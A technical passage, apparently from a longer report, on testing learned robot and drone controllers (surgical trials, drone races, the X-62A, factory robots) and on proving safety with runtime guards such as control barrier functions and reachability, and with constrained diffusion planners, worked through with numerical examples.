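A more widely reported animal trial in 2026 involved no autonomous planning. The Brighter Side of News' *Surgical First* reports that engineers and surgeons at the University of California San Diego removed gallbladders from two live pigs using humanoid robots that a surgeon steered from a console. The robots overheated, responded with a delay and needed repeated recalibration. In bench tests they strayed by an average of 1.3 mm when following a straight line and 10.4 mm when following a circle. Mechanical error that large could send an instrument into an artery 5 mm from its intended path, even if the plan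 were perfect.

### Drone races against human pilots

Drone racing allows many more attempts than animal surgery, and teams accept crashes as normal. In June 2022, a learned policy beat three champion pilots in time trials in Zurich. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) notes that a motion-capture system gave the policy almost perfect knowledge of the drone's position. The policy also flew closer to the gate edges than the pilots did. A racing reward encourages this, but a drone flying near people needs wider margins.

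Swift, another system from Zurich, raced champions using its own camera and motion sensors. Its developers reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it won 15 of 25 races. It lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower. It therefore crashed in about a third of its races.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone from Delft University of Technology that won a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers banned external tracking and allowed one forward-facing camera. The course was two laps through 11 gates, each 1.5 metres wide, in an indoor hall. The drone reached 28 metres per second and beat three human world champions in a knockout. A small neural network sent commands directly to its motors 500 times a second, and nobody steered it during the race.

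None of the Delft drone's three human opponents recorded a finishing time against it, and the drone did not record one in the final either. At least two other autonomous entries failed to finish races that their human opponents completed. The knockout shows that one team's drone could beat champions on that track, and that both people and machines often fail to complete a course at racing speed.

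Bahnam and colleagues are unusually open about their crashes. The groups below are not independent, because a flight may belong to more than one.

| Flights | Completed | Known causes of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Most reliable network | 38 of 43 | Mostly development or hardware problems |
| Network that won the time trial | 5 of 7 | Overloaded motion sensor in both crashes |
| Recorded flights with interference on the camera cable | 8 of 10 | Camera failure in one, 75% of images corrupted in the other |

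The motion sensor could measure accelerations up to 16 g (16 times the acceleration of gravity). Hard turns combined with vibration exceeded that range, and the sensor then gave badly wrong readings. The software's estimate of the drone's position and motion drifted, and the drone hit a gate that the software had placed somewhere else. To correct for this, the team compared each reading with the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone, and used the prediction when the two differed too much. The next three flights all succeeded, which is encouraging, but three is a small sample.

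Other research teams have had less success against people. *On Your Own* (2025) reports a race without external tracking that the human pilot won, with a best lap of 5.04 seconds against the drone's 5.60. The Delft drone also lost a race at Abu Dhabi in which four autonomous drones flew together. It could not detect other aircraft and hit one while trying to lap it.

Being hit by a drone at these speeds would be dangerous. The Delft drone weighs 966 grams, so at its top speed it carries about 385 joules (½ × 0.966 × 28.2²), roughly 26 times the FAA's Category 2 injury limit of 14.9 joules. Indoor races have no gusts or rain, which delivery drones regularly have to handle.

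### A fighter aircraft with a safety pilot

Learned controllers have also flown a full-size jet, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for test flying. In 2023, in a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, they flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the controller off. DARPA said in 2024 that the pilots had not needed to during the dogfights, but it did not say which aircraft had won.

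The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and its engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. Repeated changes help to fix faults, but they make the flights weaker evidence of reliability because the flights did not all test the same system.

A safety pilot also has little time to act. DARPA reported that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (536 metres per second). If that was the speed at which they were closing, the pilot had about 1.1 seconds to notice a bad manoeuvre and change course. Engineers therefore have to enforce separation before the aircraft get that close. (Many ordinary F-16s have automatic ground-collision avoidance for the same reason.)

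### Factory robots and the time between interventions

In a factory, where a robot repeats its work all day, a natural measure is the average time between human interventions, which is the hours of operation divided by the number of times somebody had to help. A robot that places a part every 30 seconds and needs help once in a ten-hour shift makes 1,200 placements per intervention. That would be an impressive result for a learned policy, but a production line with 50 such robots would need help every 12 minutes on average.

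Most of the published figures come from companies that sell the robots or their software. Physical Intelligence, which developed π0, reported in November 2025 that a later model, π\*0.6, had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These are long runs for learned manipulation, but they may have included errors, because a robot can keep working after a failed attempt.

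Also in November 2025, the humanoid maker Figure said its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over more than 1,250 hours. Figure aimed to place over 99% of parts correctly and to need no interventions during a shift. Even at 99%, the robots would have misplaced about 900 of those parts. The company also reported that the forearm broke down more often than any other part of the robot, a kind of wear that a short laboratory trial or a simulated joint cannot show.

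Neither company's figures measure safety around people. A car plant normally keeps workers behind fences while its welding lines run. Intervention counts may also include harmless events, such as someone straightening a part, and miss dangerous movements that the robot corrects without help.

Interventions create one direct risk, because each may bring a person within the robot's reach. Most of the deaths in Layne's study happened during maintenance. A learned robot that drops a part every hour could expose workers more often than a programmed one that jams once a week, unless workers can free the part from outside the fence or with the power locked off.

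### Where simulation and hardware disagreed

The Delft team ran each of its racing networks 100 times in a simulator that varied the drone's physical properties by up to 30%. The simulated times closely matched those of real flights, but the crash rates were less accurate because the simulator did not reproduce the errors in vision-based position estimates that caused some of the real crashes.

Simulation can also be too pessimistic. Yee and colleagues tested 31 versions of their policy in a simulated abdomen before choosing one. In 3 of its 16 simulated runs, the chosen version forced an instrument more than 10 mm from its entry point. In about 18 minutes on the real arms, with a rabbit cadaver, the deviation never exceeded 0.23 mm. One possible reason is that the researchers gave the simulated organs typical stiffness values instead of matching them to a specimen. The simulation may still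 have been useful for comparing versions, but its violation rate did not predict the real one.

Delay was the hardest problem to detect from recorded data alone. On the instruments used for the first recordings, the depth sensor lagged about a third of a second behind the tilt sensor, so the recordings paired an instrument's current angle with an earlier depth. Yee and colleagues found this by having a robot arm move the instrument along a known path. They then trained one policy on corrected recordings and another on uncorrected ones. In simulation, the first policy lifted the appendix without a violation in 81% of runs and the second in 19%. The second policy had scored better on the usual offline test, which compares a policy's actions with recorded ones.

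## Proofs about a guard placed around the planner

Even long hardware trials cover only a small part of what a learned planner might do, and retraining the planner makes the old results less relevant. Many engineers therefore accept that the planner will sometimes be wrong and add a runtime guard, a separate component that checks each proposed action and changes or blocks unsafe ones. A guard can be much simpler than the planner, so engineers can often prove mathematically what it will allow.

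### Why only the guard needs a proof

The idea is older than learned planners. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which let engineers try new control software on a running machine without relying on the software for safety. An untrusted planner proposes actions, and a monitor predicts the result of each one. If the predicted result is acceptable, a switching rule passes the action on. Otherwise it hands control to a simple, well-understood fallback controller.

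The proof relies on recoverable states, from which the fallback controller can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely. Suppose the machine starts in such a state, and the switching rule allows an action only if the machine will stay within its limits and end up in another recoverable state. If an action fails this check, the fallback controller takes over while the machine is still in a recoverable state. The machine therefore never breaks a limit, whatever the planner proposes.

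Developers can retrain or replace the planner without redoing the proof, because the proof does not depend on how the planner works. It still depends on the monitor's model of the machine, the state estimate, the fallback controller and the guard finishing its check on time. If the planner and the guard share a processor, an overloaded planner could delay the guard, which is a good reason to run them on separate hardware.

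Shielding, a related method from reinforcement learning, works well for preventing steps from being done in the wrong order. The designer describes the task as a limited number of states and actions, and a program works out in advance which actions to block because they could lead to a violation. In gallbladder surgery, a shield could forbid cutting the artery until the clips are closed, but it would need a way to detect whether they are closed. In the rabbit trial by Yee and colleagues, the output of the phase-recognition network usually did not match the surgeon's assessment, so a shield that relied on it would often apply the wrong rule.

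### Control barrier functions

Simplex either accepts the planner's action or replaces it. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a function h of the machine's state that is zero or positive exactly where the machine is safe. The guard permits only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h is large and may fall quickly. At the limit, h is zero and may not fall at all. To show that h never becomes negative, multiply it by e^(αt) and differentiate:

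d/dt (h e^(αt)) = (dh/dt + αh) e^(αt) ≥ 0.

The product never decreases, so h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt). If the machine starts inside the limit, it stays inside.

Many actions usually satisfy the condition, so the guard chooses the one closest to the planner's proposal:

minimise ‖u − u_planner‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where u is the command sent to the machine. If the planner's action already satisfies the condition, the guard leaves it unchanged.

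Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.5. At d = 0.9 metres, h is 0.4. With α = 2 per second, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −0.8, so the robot may approach at no more than 0.8 metres per second. If the planner outputs an approach speed of 1.0, the guard reduces it to 0.8. A sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second would stay the same because it does not bring the robot closer. The approach limit falls to 0.4 metres per second at 0.7 metres and to 0.1 at 0.55 metres.

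The derivation assumes that the guard corrects the speed continuously. If it acted only once every half second, which is how often π0 replans, the robot could travel 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 metres before the next correction and use up its whole margin. With any longer interval, the robot could break the limit, so the guard has to keep checking between the planner's updates.

The condition is harder to meet when a person walks towards the robot. If the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, h falls at that rate even when the robot stands still. At 0.9 metres, the robot would have to retreat at 0.8 metres per second to satisfy the condition. An arm bolted to a bench may not have room to retreat, and the guard then has no acceptable action.

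### When the distance estimate is wrong

Suppose the person is again standing still 0.9 metres away, but the sensors overestimate every distance by 0.2 metres. The guard calculates h from an estimated distance of 1.1 metres, gets 0.6 instead of 0.4, and permits an approach at up to 1.2 metres per second. The planner's request for 1.0 metres per second now passes unchanged. If the planner keeps requesting an approach, the estimated distance falls towards 0.5 metres and the real distance towards 0.3 metres.

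The guard has worked as proved, but the proof covers only the estimated distance. In the robot's log, h would stay above zero throughout, so an engineer who checked only the log would find no violation. Old data have a similar effect, because the person may have moved closer since the camera took its picture.

If engineers know that the error never exceeds 0.2 metres, they can subtract that amount from the estimate before calculating h. The robot then keeps at least 0.5 metres away even with the largest overestimate. When the sensors are accurate, the robot stops at 0.7 metres, and when they underestimate the distance by 0.2 metres, it stops at 0.9, which may be too far to hand anything over. The proof now also depends on the 0.2-metre bound, which engineers usually have to support with statistics from tests.

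### Including the stopping distance

The simple function h = d − 0.5 assumes that the robot can change its speed immediately. A real arm has mass, and its motors control acceleration. The difference matters most when α is large. With α = 10 per second, the guard permits 4 metres per second at a distance of 0.9 metres. An arm that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 1.6 metres to stop from that speed, but it has only 0.4 metres before it reaches the 0.5-metre limit.

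A better function subtracts the distance that the arm needs for braking:

h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2b),

where v is the approach speed and b is the greatest deceleration the arm can achieve. At 0.9 metres and 1 metre per second, the braking distance is 0.1 metres, so h is 0.3. Differentiating h shows that the acceleration a must satisfy

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With α = 2 again, this gives a ≤ −2 metres per second squared, so the arm must start slowing down. When h reaches zero, it must brake at the full 5 metres per second squared. Full braking keeps h constant, because the distance to the person and the braking distance shrink at the same rate. For a stationary person, the guard therefore always has at least one action available.

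The guarantee holds only if the arm can decelerate at b or more. If a worn brake or a heavy part reduces the deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the arm needs 12.5 cm instead of 10 cm to stop from 1 metre per second, and may end up 2.5 cm past the limit. The stopping-distance calculation also needs a term for reaction time, just as the protective separation distance includes one.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

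Finding a suitable h by hand is practical for one arm and one distance, but much harder for a drone in gusty wind. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method for calculating it. Let ℓ(x) be the margin in state x, such as the distance to a person minus 0.5 metres, and let V(x) be the smallest margin the machine will have from then on if it responds as well as possible to the worst disturbance. A computer starts with V = ℓ and repeatedly updates every state:

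V(x) ← min( ℓ(x), max over actions of min over disturbances of V(next state) ).

The update repeats until the values stop changing. The Hamilton–Jacobi equation is the continuous-time version of this update. Wherever V is positive, the machine can avoid a violation under any disturbance within the stated bounds. The guard can therefore let the planner's commands through there, and apply the action that best avoids a violation when V gets close to zero.

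For the braking arm and a stationary person, V is the same as the h that includes stopping distance. If the person may walk towards the arm at up to 1.6 metres per second, V must also include the distance they cover while the arm brakes. Braking from 1 metre per second takes 0.2 seconds, so the person can cover 0.32 metres. If the limit applies only until the arm has stopped, a distance of 0.9 metres gives V = 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.32 = −0.02. The arm is then too close to guarantee the limit, but the guard designed for a stationary person would still classify it as safe.

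The main drawback is that the number of values to calculate grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points for each variable, a model with two variables needs 10,000 values. A model with six needs a trillion, or 4 terabytes at four bytes each. A basic drone model has 12 variables (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation speed) and would need 10^24 values. Researchers can split the problem into smaller parts or train a network to approximate V, but they must then also show that the approximation is safe.

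A guard needs less computation if it considers only one prepared fallback manoeuvre. It calculates the reachable set, which is all the states the machine could reach during the next planned action and the fallback that would follow it. If none of these states breaks a limit, the guard allows the action. This method is often more cautious than full Hamilton–Jacobi reachability because it doesn't consider other possible escapes.

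### AEGIS and the limits of its theorem

AEGIS applies a control barrier function to a vision-language-action model. According to *VLSA*, a separate vision-language model identifies the single obstacle most likely to get in the way. Other software finds that obstacle in the camera image, uses depth measurements to locate its surface, and fits the smallest ellipsoid around the measured points. A second ellipsoid represents the robot's gripper, and the barrier function h is the distance between the two ellipsoids. The correction takes about 0.36 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of the control cycle.

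The researchers tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, which has 16 tasks with two obstacle arrangements each. They ran each arrangement 50 times, for 1,600 episodes in all. The planner was π0.5, a successor to π0, and they tested it with translation only and with the full set of movements, including rotation.

| Movements allowed | Collision-free, π0.5 alone (%) | Collision-free, with AEGIS (%) | Task success, π0.5 alone (%) | Task success, with AEGIS (%) |
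|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 18.7 | 77.9 | 50.9 | 68.1 |
| Full action space | 17.1 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 67.5 |

This is a large improvement, and task success also rose on average. *VLSA* suggests that the unguarded policy often knocked over obstacles that then hid the object it needed. But 22% to 31% of episodes still included a collision, even though the paper proves that the gripper will not hit the obstacle.

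These results are consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the software has identified the right obstacle and that each ellipsoid completely encloses the real object. The researchers attribute the remaining collisions mainly to violations of these assumptions. Sometimes the vision-language model chose the wrong obstacle, or the software put it in the wrong place. The software also discards the farthest 20% of measured points to remove noise, which can make the ellipsoid too small. The theorem covers only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could also hit something.

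*VLSA* plots an example run in which h stayed above zero, as the theory predicts. This shows that the controller worked, but h measures the distance to the estimated ellipsoid, so it does not account for any corner that sticks out of it. The simulations' motion model also assumes that the gripper reaches the commanded speed immediately, so the theorem does not cover stopping distance. The researchers tried AEGIS on a real arm in two tasks and presented the results in a video. This shows that AEGIS can run on hardware, but not how often it prevents a collision.

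### Obstacles that move

The vision-language model in AEGIS is too slow to run at every step. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter called KNOWS that can follow moving obstacles. KNOWS uses one of the policy's attention heads, a part of the network that weights different areas of the image, to find the object the policy is about to approach. It treats all other tracked objects as obstacles and updates their positions 20 times a second. If no safe action exists, it stops the robot.

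Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared KNOWS with a filter that received the obstacle's true position at the start but never updated it. The table gives averages over the four groups of tasks.

| Guard on π0.5 | Static obstacle: collisions (%) | Static obstacle: success without collision (%) | Moving obstacle: collisions (%) | Moving obstacle: success without collision (%) |
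|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 16 | 76 | 21 |
| Position fixed at the start | 21 | 59 | 71 | 26 |
| KNOWS | 27 | 57 | 27 | 56 |

With a static obstacle, the guard that used a fixed obstacle position worked slightly better than KNOWS, probably because the position came directly from the simulator and had no perception error. Once the obstacle moved, that guard was barely better than no guard. This is strong evidence that the state estimate is important, since the fixed-position guard used a similar barrier method in both cases and failed because its information was out of date.

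With KNOWS, collisions still occur in about a quarter of runs, and Park and colleagues call its h a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate. Like AEGIS, KNOWS protects only the gripper. The whole filter takes 49.3 milliseconds on average, nearly all of the 50-millisecond control cycle, so on a slower computer it would have to act on older positions or run less often.

A bigger concern near people is that KNOWS gets part of its safety information from the policy it is meant to guard. A robot has to touch things to do its job, so any collision guard must distinguish allowed contact from collisions. KNOWS infers which contact is allowed from the policy's attention. If the policy targets the wrong object, KNOWS may exempt that object from protection, though it exempts nothing when no object clearly stands out. This is a reasonable compromise for moving bowls around a table, but permission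 to touch a person should come from a source independent of the policy.

### Fallbacks when stopping is unsafe

All of these guards need a safe action to fall back on when the planner's proposal fails. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that interrupting a physical action halfway can itself create a hazard, and recommends testing robots by withdrawing permission to act at random points. For many machines, the fallback is a sequence of movements, so the guard has to intervene while the machine still has enough time, space and energy to complete it.

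A drone's usual fallback is to fly to a landing site. For this fallback, h is the remaining energy minus the energy needed to land. Suppose the site is 1.5 km away, the drone flies at 15 metres per second, and descent takes 20 seconds. At an average power of 600 watts, the trip takes 120 seconds and uses 20 watt-hours. A headwind of 5 metres per second would increase this to 170 seconds and about 28 watt-hours. A guard that assumes this headwind as the worst case would turn the drone back while it still had at least 28 watt-hours left, even on a calm day.

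If the drone loses its position estimate, it may have to descend where it is. In the same wind, it could drift 100 metres during those 20 seconds. It therefore needs a much larger clear area than it would for a normal landing, and over a crowded street there may be no safe descent. The guard would have to keep the drone away from such places before the sensor fails, because it can't solve the problem afterwards.

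A humanoid that can't stop upright may have to collapse in a controlled way, bending its knees and folding its body before it hits the floor. If a 60 kg robot topples with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up, it can release about 530 joules. Lowering the centre of mass to 0.4 metres first leaves about 235 joules for the fall, provided the motors absorb the rest. Folding also keeps the robot from falling full length. The separation distance for a humanoid therefore has to cover the area it might fall into as well as the distance it needs to stop walking.

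Whether a surgical instrument should hold still or withdraw depends on what it is doing. An instrument with nothing between its jaws can usually withdraw along the path it entered by. If it is holding tissue, withdrawing may tear the tissue, so it is often better to hold on, but gently. If breathing moves the tissue by 10 mm, an instrument with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre pulls with up to 10 newtons, while one with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre pulls with up to 1 newton. If the instrument is cutting with an electric current, the guard should switch off the current before doing anything else.

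In current trials, the final fallback is usually a surgeon, as with the fourth rabbit in the trial by Yee and colleagues. That worked because the surgeon was ready and nothing was bleeding. To rely on a surgeon in general, engineers would have to show that the instrument can hold safely until the surgeon notices and takes over.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best field evidence for this kind of guard comes from fighter aircraft, where it protects against the mistakes of human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The pilot can override it.

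Before Auto GCAS, pilots often flew undamaged aircraft into the ground because they were distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. In one case, a student in Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system began to pull the aircraft up as he came to.

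The exact number of saves is uncertain. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave the higher totals in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's undated page has the same totals but describes a 2020 installation as upcoming, so the 2026 statement may repeat an old count. Some of the pilots might have recovered without the system, though this is unlikely for one who was unconscious.

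Judging a guard's reliability requires counting its failures as well as its saves. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide for developers of similar software, reports that F-16s have had no crashes of the kind the system is meant to prevent in the more than eight years since installation, which is impressive for a fleet of hundreds of aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but the saves alone can't establish that figure, because twelve successes and no failures would still be consistent with a failure rate of around 20%.

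The F-16 is also an easier case than a robot beside a person. Mountains don't move, engineers know the aircraft's performance well, and the system needs to protect against only one kind of accident. FAA VAIL Project ranks "do no harm" first, so if the software can't verify the aircraft's orientation, it switches itself off and leaves the pilot in control. A robot's guard should normally start the fallback instead, because switching itself off would leave an untrusted planner in control.

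### Too much caution and unfamiliar states

*FAA VAIL Project* ranks avoiding interference second and preventing a crash third, because pilots will turn off a system that keeps interrupting them. A test of a version for light aircraft shows how hard this balance is to get right. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, simulated more than 60,000 situations in a Cessna 172. The guard prevented a crash in 98.45% of the cases where it activated. Many failures happened near stall speed and in steep mountains, where the aircraft had little ability to climb away.

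The researchers also replayed more than 8,000 real flights, none of which had ended in a crash. In 34.05% of them, the guard would have intervened at least once without need, mostly near airports, where the aircraft might be close to the ground. Some of this caution comes from the terrain map, whose compression method is designed to overestimate the height of the ground and never underestimate it. In the test area, the map was typically about 15 feet (4.6 metres) too high. Reducing such margins would cut unnecessary interventions but leave less room for errors in the predicted path.

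A robot arm can usually tolerate more false alarms than an aircraft, because an unnecessary pause may delay work by only a few seconds. But workers may bypass a guard that keeps stopping production. A guard can also stop useful work while still meeting its proven guarantees. If a policy keeps heading straight for an obstacle, a simple barrier condition slows the robot to a standstill in front of it, where the robot stays, safe but stuck, until the policy tries another route. This is why the veto in VLN-SAFE eventually lets a blocked step through.

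Guards can also push a policy into states it rarely encountered in training. *VLSA* describes AEGIS lifting the gripper over an obstacle to an unusual height, after which the policy sometimes moved erratically and failed to return to its task. In the longest tasks with full movement, AEGIS raised the collision-free share from 16.5% to 59.8%, but task success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. In the longest tasks with a static obstacle in the robot's path, success also fell with KNOWS, from 47% to 35%. Unfamiliar states may explain part of that drop. But the guard had 48% success in the same test when it was given the obstacle's true fixed position, so perception errors or too many forbidden objects probably explain much of the drop.

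The size of this effect seems to depend on the policy and the test. In the *SafeDojo* comparison, AEGIS completed fewer tasks than any other method, but in its developers' own tests it raised the average success rate. *VLSA* recommends adding training examples from the states the guard creates. Developers could also keep the guard on during training, so that the policy learns how to continue after a correction. However, the policy might learn to rely on those corrections and propose more unsafe actions, which would make any failure of the guard more dangerous. Developers can check for this by comparing how often the guard intervenes before and after training, and by testing the policy in simulation with the guard switched off.

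## Limits built into the generation of the plan

A runtime guard corrects the planner's output only after it is finished. Many recent planners build a whole path gradually from random noise, so engineers can also apply the limits during this process and let the network adapt to each correction in its remaining steps.

### From noise to a path

A diffusion planner learns from recorded paths, each stored as a list of waypoints (positions at successive moments). During training, software adds random noise to these paths, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing recognisable remains. The network learns which way to shift the waypoints so that a noisy path becomes more like a recorded one. To make a new plan, the software starts from pure noise and repeats

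path ← path + γ × (shift from the network) + √(2γ) × (fresh noise),

where γ sets the step size. Liang, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Projected Diffusion Models*, use 25 stages of decreasing noise.

Flow matching, the method behind π0, adds no new noise while generating a plan. In training, the software pairs a random path with a recorded one and draws a straight line between them, and the network learns the velocity along that line. If the noise puts a waypoint at −1.0 metres and the recording puts it at 0.6, the velocity is 1.6 metres per unit of generation time, which runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished plan) and is unrelated to how long the robot takes to move. Ten steps of 0.16 metres carry the waypoint across. A new plan has no recording to set the velocity, so the network outputs roughly the average velocity of the training lines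 that pass through the current point.

Both kinds of training minimise a squared error, which hardly distinguishes a waypoint 1 cm inside a wall from one 1 cm outside it, and neither tests whether a path is valid. The network also has no information about limits that engineers add later, such as a new obstacle or a lower speed cap.

Engineers could generate many paths and throw away the invalid ones. When Huang and colleagues tried this with limits that were absent from the training data, violations remained in every task because the network so rarely produced a valid path.

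### How often unconstrained planners break limits

*Projected Coupled Diffusion for Test-Time Constrained Joint Generation* (Luan, Goh and colleagues, 2025) measured violations with up to four simulated robots on a shared floor. The tests used 100 random arrangements of starts and goals, and most methods generated 128 sets of paths for each. In the table, "projection" means moving each path to the nearest one that obeys the speed cap, and the "collision penalty" pushes paths apart without forbidding contact. The speed figures are for whichever of the four robots did worst.

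| Method, four robots | Empty map: no collision between robots (%) | Empty map: within speed cap (%) | Highways map: no collision between robots (%) | Highways map: within speed cap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained diffusion | 61.6 | 62.3 | 20.8 | 66.7 |
| Projection only | 61.5 | 100 | 21.4 | 100 |
| Collision penalty only | 100 | 35.3 | 100 | 34.6 |
| Both (Projected Coupled Diffusion) | 99.3 | 100 | 99.6 | 100 |

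On the Highways map, where the robots should all circle a central obstacle in the same direction, almost four in five unconstrained sets of paths included a collision between robots. For 47 of the 100 arrangements, none of the 128 sets brought every robot to its goal without a collision.

These rates depend heavily on the test. The network had learned from robots moving alone, and the researchers chose the speed caps afterwards, so a looser cap would have produced fewer violations. The results are good evidence that paths can resemble valid ones and still break a limit, but they don't show how often a planner trained on crowded floors would fail.

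The collision penalty made speeding worse, probably because pushing a waypoint aside lengthens the steps on either side of it. Projected Coupled Diffusion corrects this by combining the two methods, but only the speed cap is a hard limit, and 0.4% to 0.7% of the sets still contained a collision between robots.

Paths planned for a single robot can also break limits. In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, about 65% of unconstrained paths stayed within the speed cap. With projection, all paths did, but the average completion score fell from 0.93 to about 0.90.

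### Moving to the nearest permitted plan

Liang and colleagues apply projection to collisions as well as speed. Their method, Simultaneous MRMP Diffusion (MRMP stands for multi-robot motion planning), treats the paths of all the robots as one long list of numbers. It denoises the list slightly, replaces the result with the nearest list that satisfies every limit, and repeats until no noise is left:

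path ← P(path + γ × (shift from the network) + √(2γ) × (fresh noise)).

Here P(x) is the permitted plan x′ with the smallest squared distance ‖x′ − x‖² from x. The last operation is a projection, so the finished plan is within the limits if that projection succeeds.

Suppose a denoising step puts two robots 0.4 metres apart at the same moment, and the minimum is 0.5. The projection moves each robot 0.05 metres, because that gives the nearest permitted plan. Its squared distance from the original plan is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, compared with 0.1² = 0.01 if one robot made the whole correction. The next denoising step might bring the robots back to 0.48 metres apart, and the next projection would then move each by only 0.01 metres.

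The correction also affects other waypoints. If a robot can travel at most 0.1 metres between waypoints and is already at that limit, moving one waypoint 0.05 metres sideways lengthens the step before it to √(0.1² + 0.05²), or about 0.112 metres. This exceeds the speed cap, so the projection has to adjust the neighbouring waypoints at the same time.

### Why speed caps are easier than separation

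A set of plans is convex if every weighted average of two permitted plans is also permitted. Speed caps have this property. If two plans never move a robot more than 0.1 metres between waypoints, neither does their average, because each of its steps averages two steps within the cap. For any plan, a convex set contains exactly one nearest permitted plan, and a solver that keeps reducing the distance will reach it. Liang and colleagues cite a proof that repeated projection onto a convex set produces plans within the limits, under mild conditions.

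The set of plans that keep robots a minimum distance apart is not convex, so the average of two permitted plans may not be permitted. For example, if a robot passes 0.5 metres to the left of another in one permitted plan and 0.5 metres to the right in a second, the average of the plans puts both robots in the same place. A solver can therefore settle on a poor correction, or fail to find one even though a valid plan exists.

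The augmented Lagrangian method makes this search easier. The software keeps the speed caps and the start and goal positions as hard limits, but temporarily allows robots to come too close and charges for it. For one pair of robots, a simplified version minimises

movement + ν × shortfall + ρ × shortfall²,

where movement is the sum of the squared shifts, the shortfall is the missing distance, ν is a price and ρ is a fixed weight. After each attempt, the software raises the price:

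ν ← ν + ρ × shortfall.

The multiplier ν resembles the one on violations in constrained reinforcement learning, except that it applies to a particular pair of robots at a particular waypoint, not to an average over many runs. In the example with a 0.4-metre gap, take ρ = 1 and start with ν = 0. The first solution widens the gap to 46.7 cm, where it would stay with the squared penalty alone. Raising ν widens it to 47.8 cm, then 48.5 cm, and the gap keeps approaching 50 cm. A larger ρ speeds this up. Because the gap approaches 50 cm from below, the software stops slightly short of it, so a careful engineer would set the minimum a little above 50 cm.

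The method makes a valid plan more likely but does not guarantee one. Liang and colleagues tested it on random maps, with 250 cases for each row below. A case counts as a success if no robot collides with anything. MMD, an earlier method, generates a path for each robot with a diffusion model and uses a search to resolve conflicts. The grid search uses no learning.

| Obstacles | Robots | Plain diffusion (%) | MMD (%) | Simultaneous MRMP Diffusion (%) | Grid search (%) |
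|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 78.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 3 | 5.2 | 92.8 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 83.2 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 72.8 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 3 | 0 | 66.0 | 100 | 96.8 |
| 20 | 6 | 0 | 43.6 | 100 | 94.4 |
| 20 | 9 | 0 | 27.2 | 96.0 | 93.2 |

This is a very large improvement over the other learned planners, but the comparison with grid search is closer. On maps that imitate warehouse shelves, grid search solved every case with nine robots, while Simultaneous MRMP Diffusion solved 93.2%. The grid search's paths were about 20% longer, according to Liang and colleagues, because it moves robots from cell to cell. A warehouse that can accept longer routes may therefore not need a learned planner.

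### Between the waypoints

All of these success rates depend on where the software checks for collisions. Simultaneous MRMP Diffusion imposes its limits only at the waypoints, as do most planners of this kind. Suppose a post is 0.3 metres wide, and one waypoint is 0.5 metres to the left of its centre and the next is 0.5 metres to the right. Both waypoints are 0.35 metres from the post's surface, so they pass the check, but a robot that drives straight from one to the other hits the post. Two robots that swap places can also pass the check and collide, because they are 0.5 metres apart both before and after the swap.

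A speed cap makes this easy to prevent, because it limits the distance L between waypoints. If a robot moves in a straight line and must stay at least r from the centre of an obstacle, it is enough to keep every waypoint at least

R = √(r² + (L/2)²)

from the centre. For the post, r is 0.15 metres if the robot is treated as a point. With waypoints 1 metre apart, R is 0.52 metres, and the path above just fails the test. With waypoints 0.1 metres apart, R is 0.158, so an extra margin of 8 mm is sufficient. Two robots can each move 0.1 metres towards the other in one step, so to stay 0.5 metres apart throughout they need 0.51 metres at the waypoints.

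The formula assumes straight lines between waypoints. A real arm or drone follows a curve, so the engineer has to add the largest distance by which that curve can deviate from the line.

### Motions that the robot can follow

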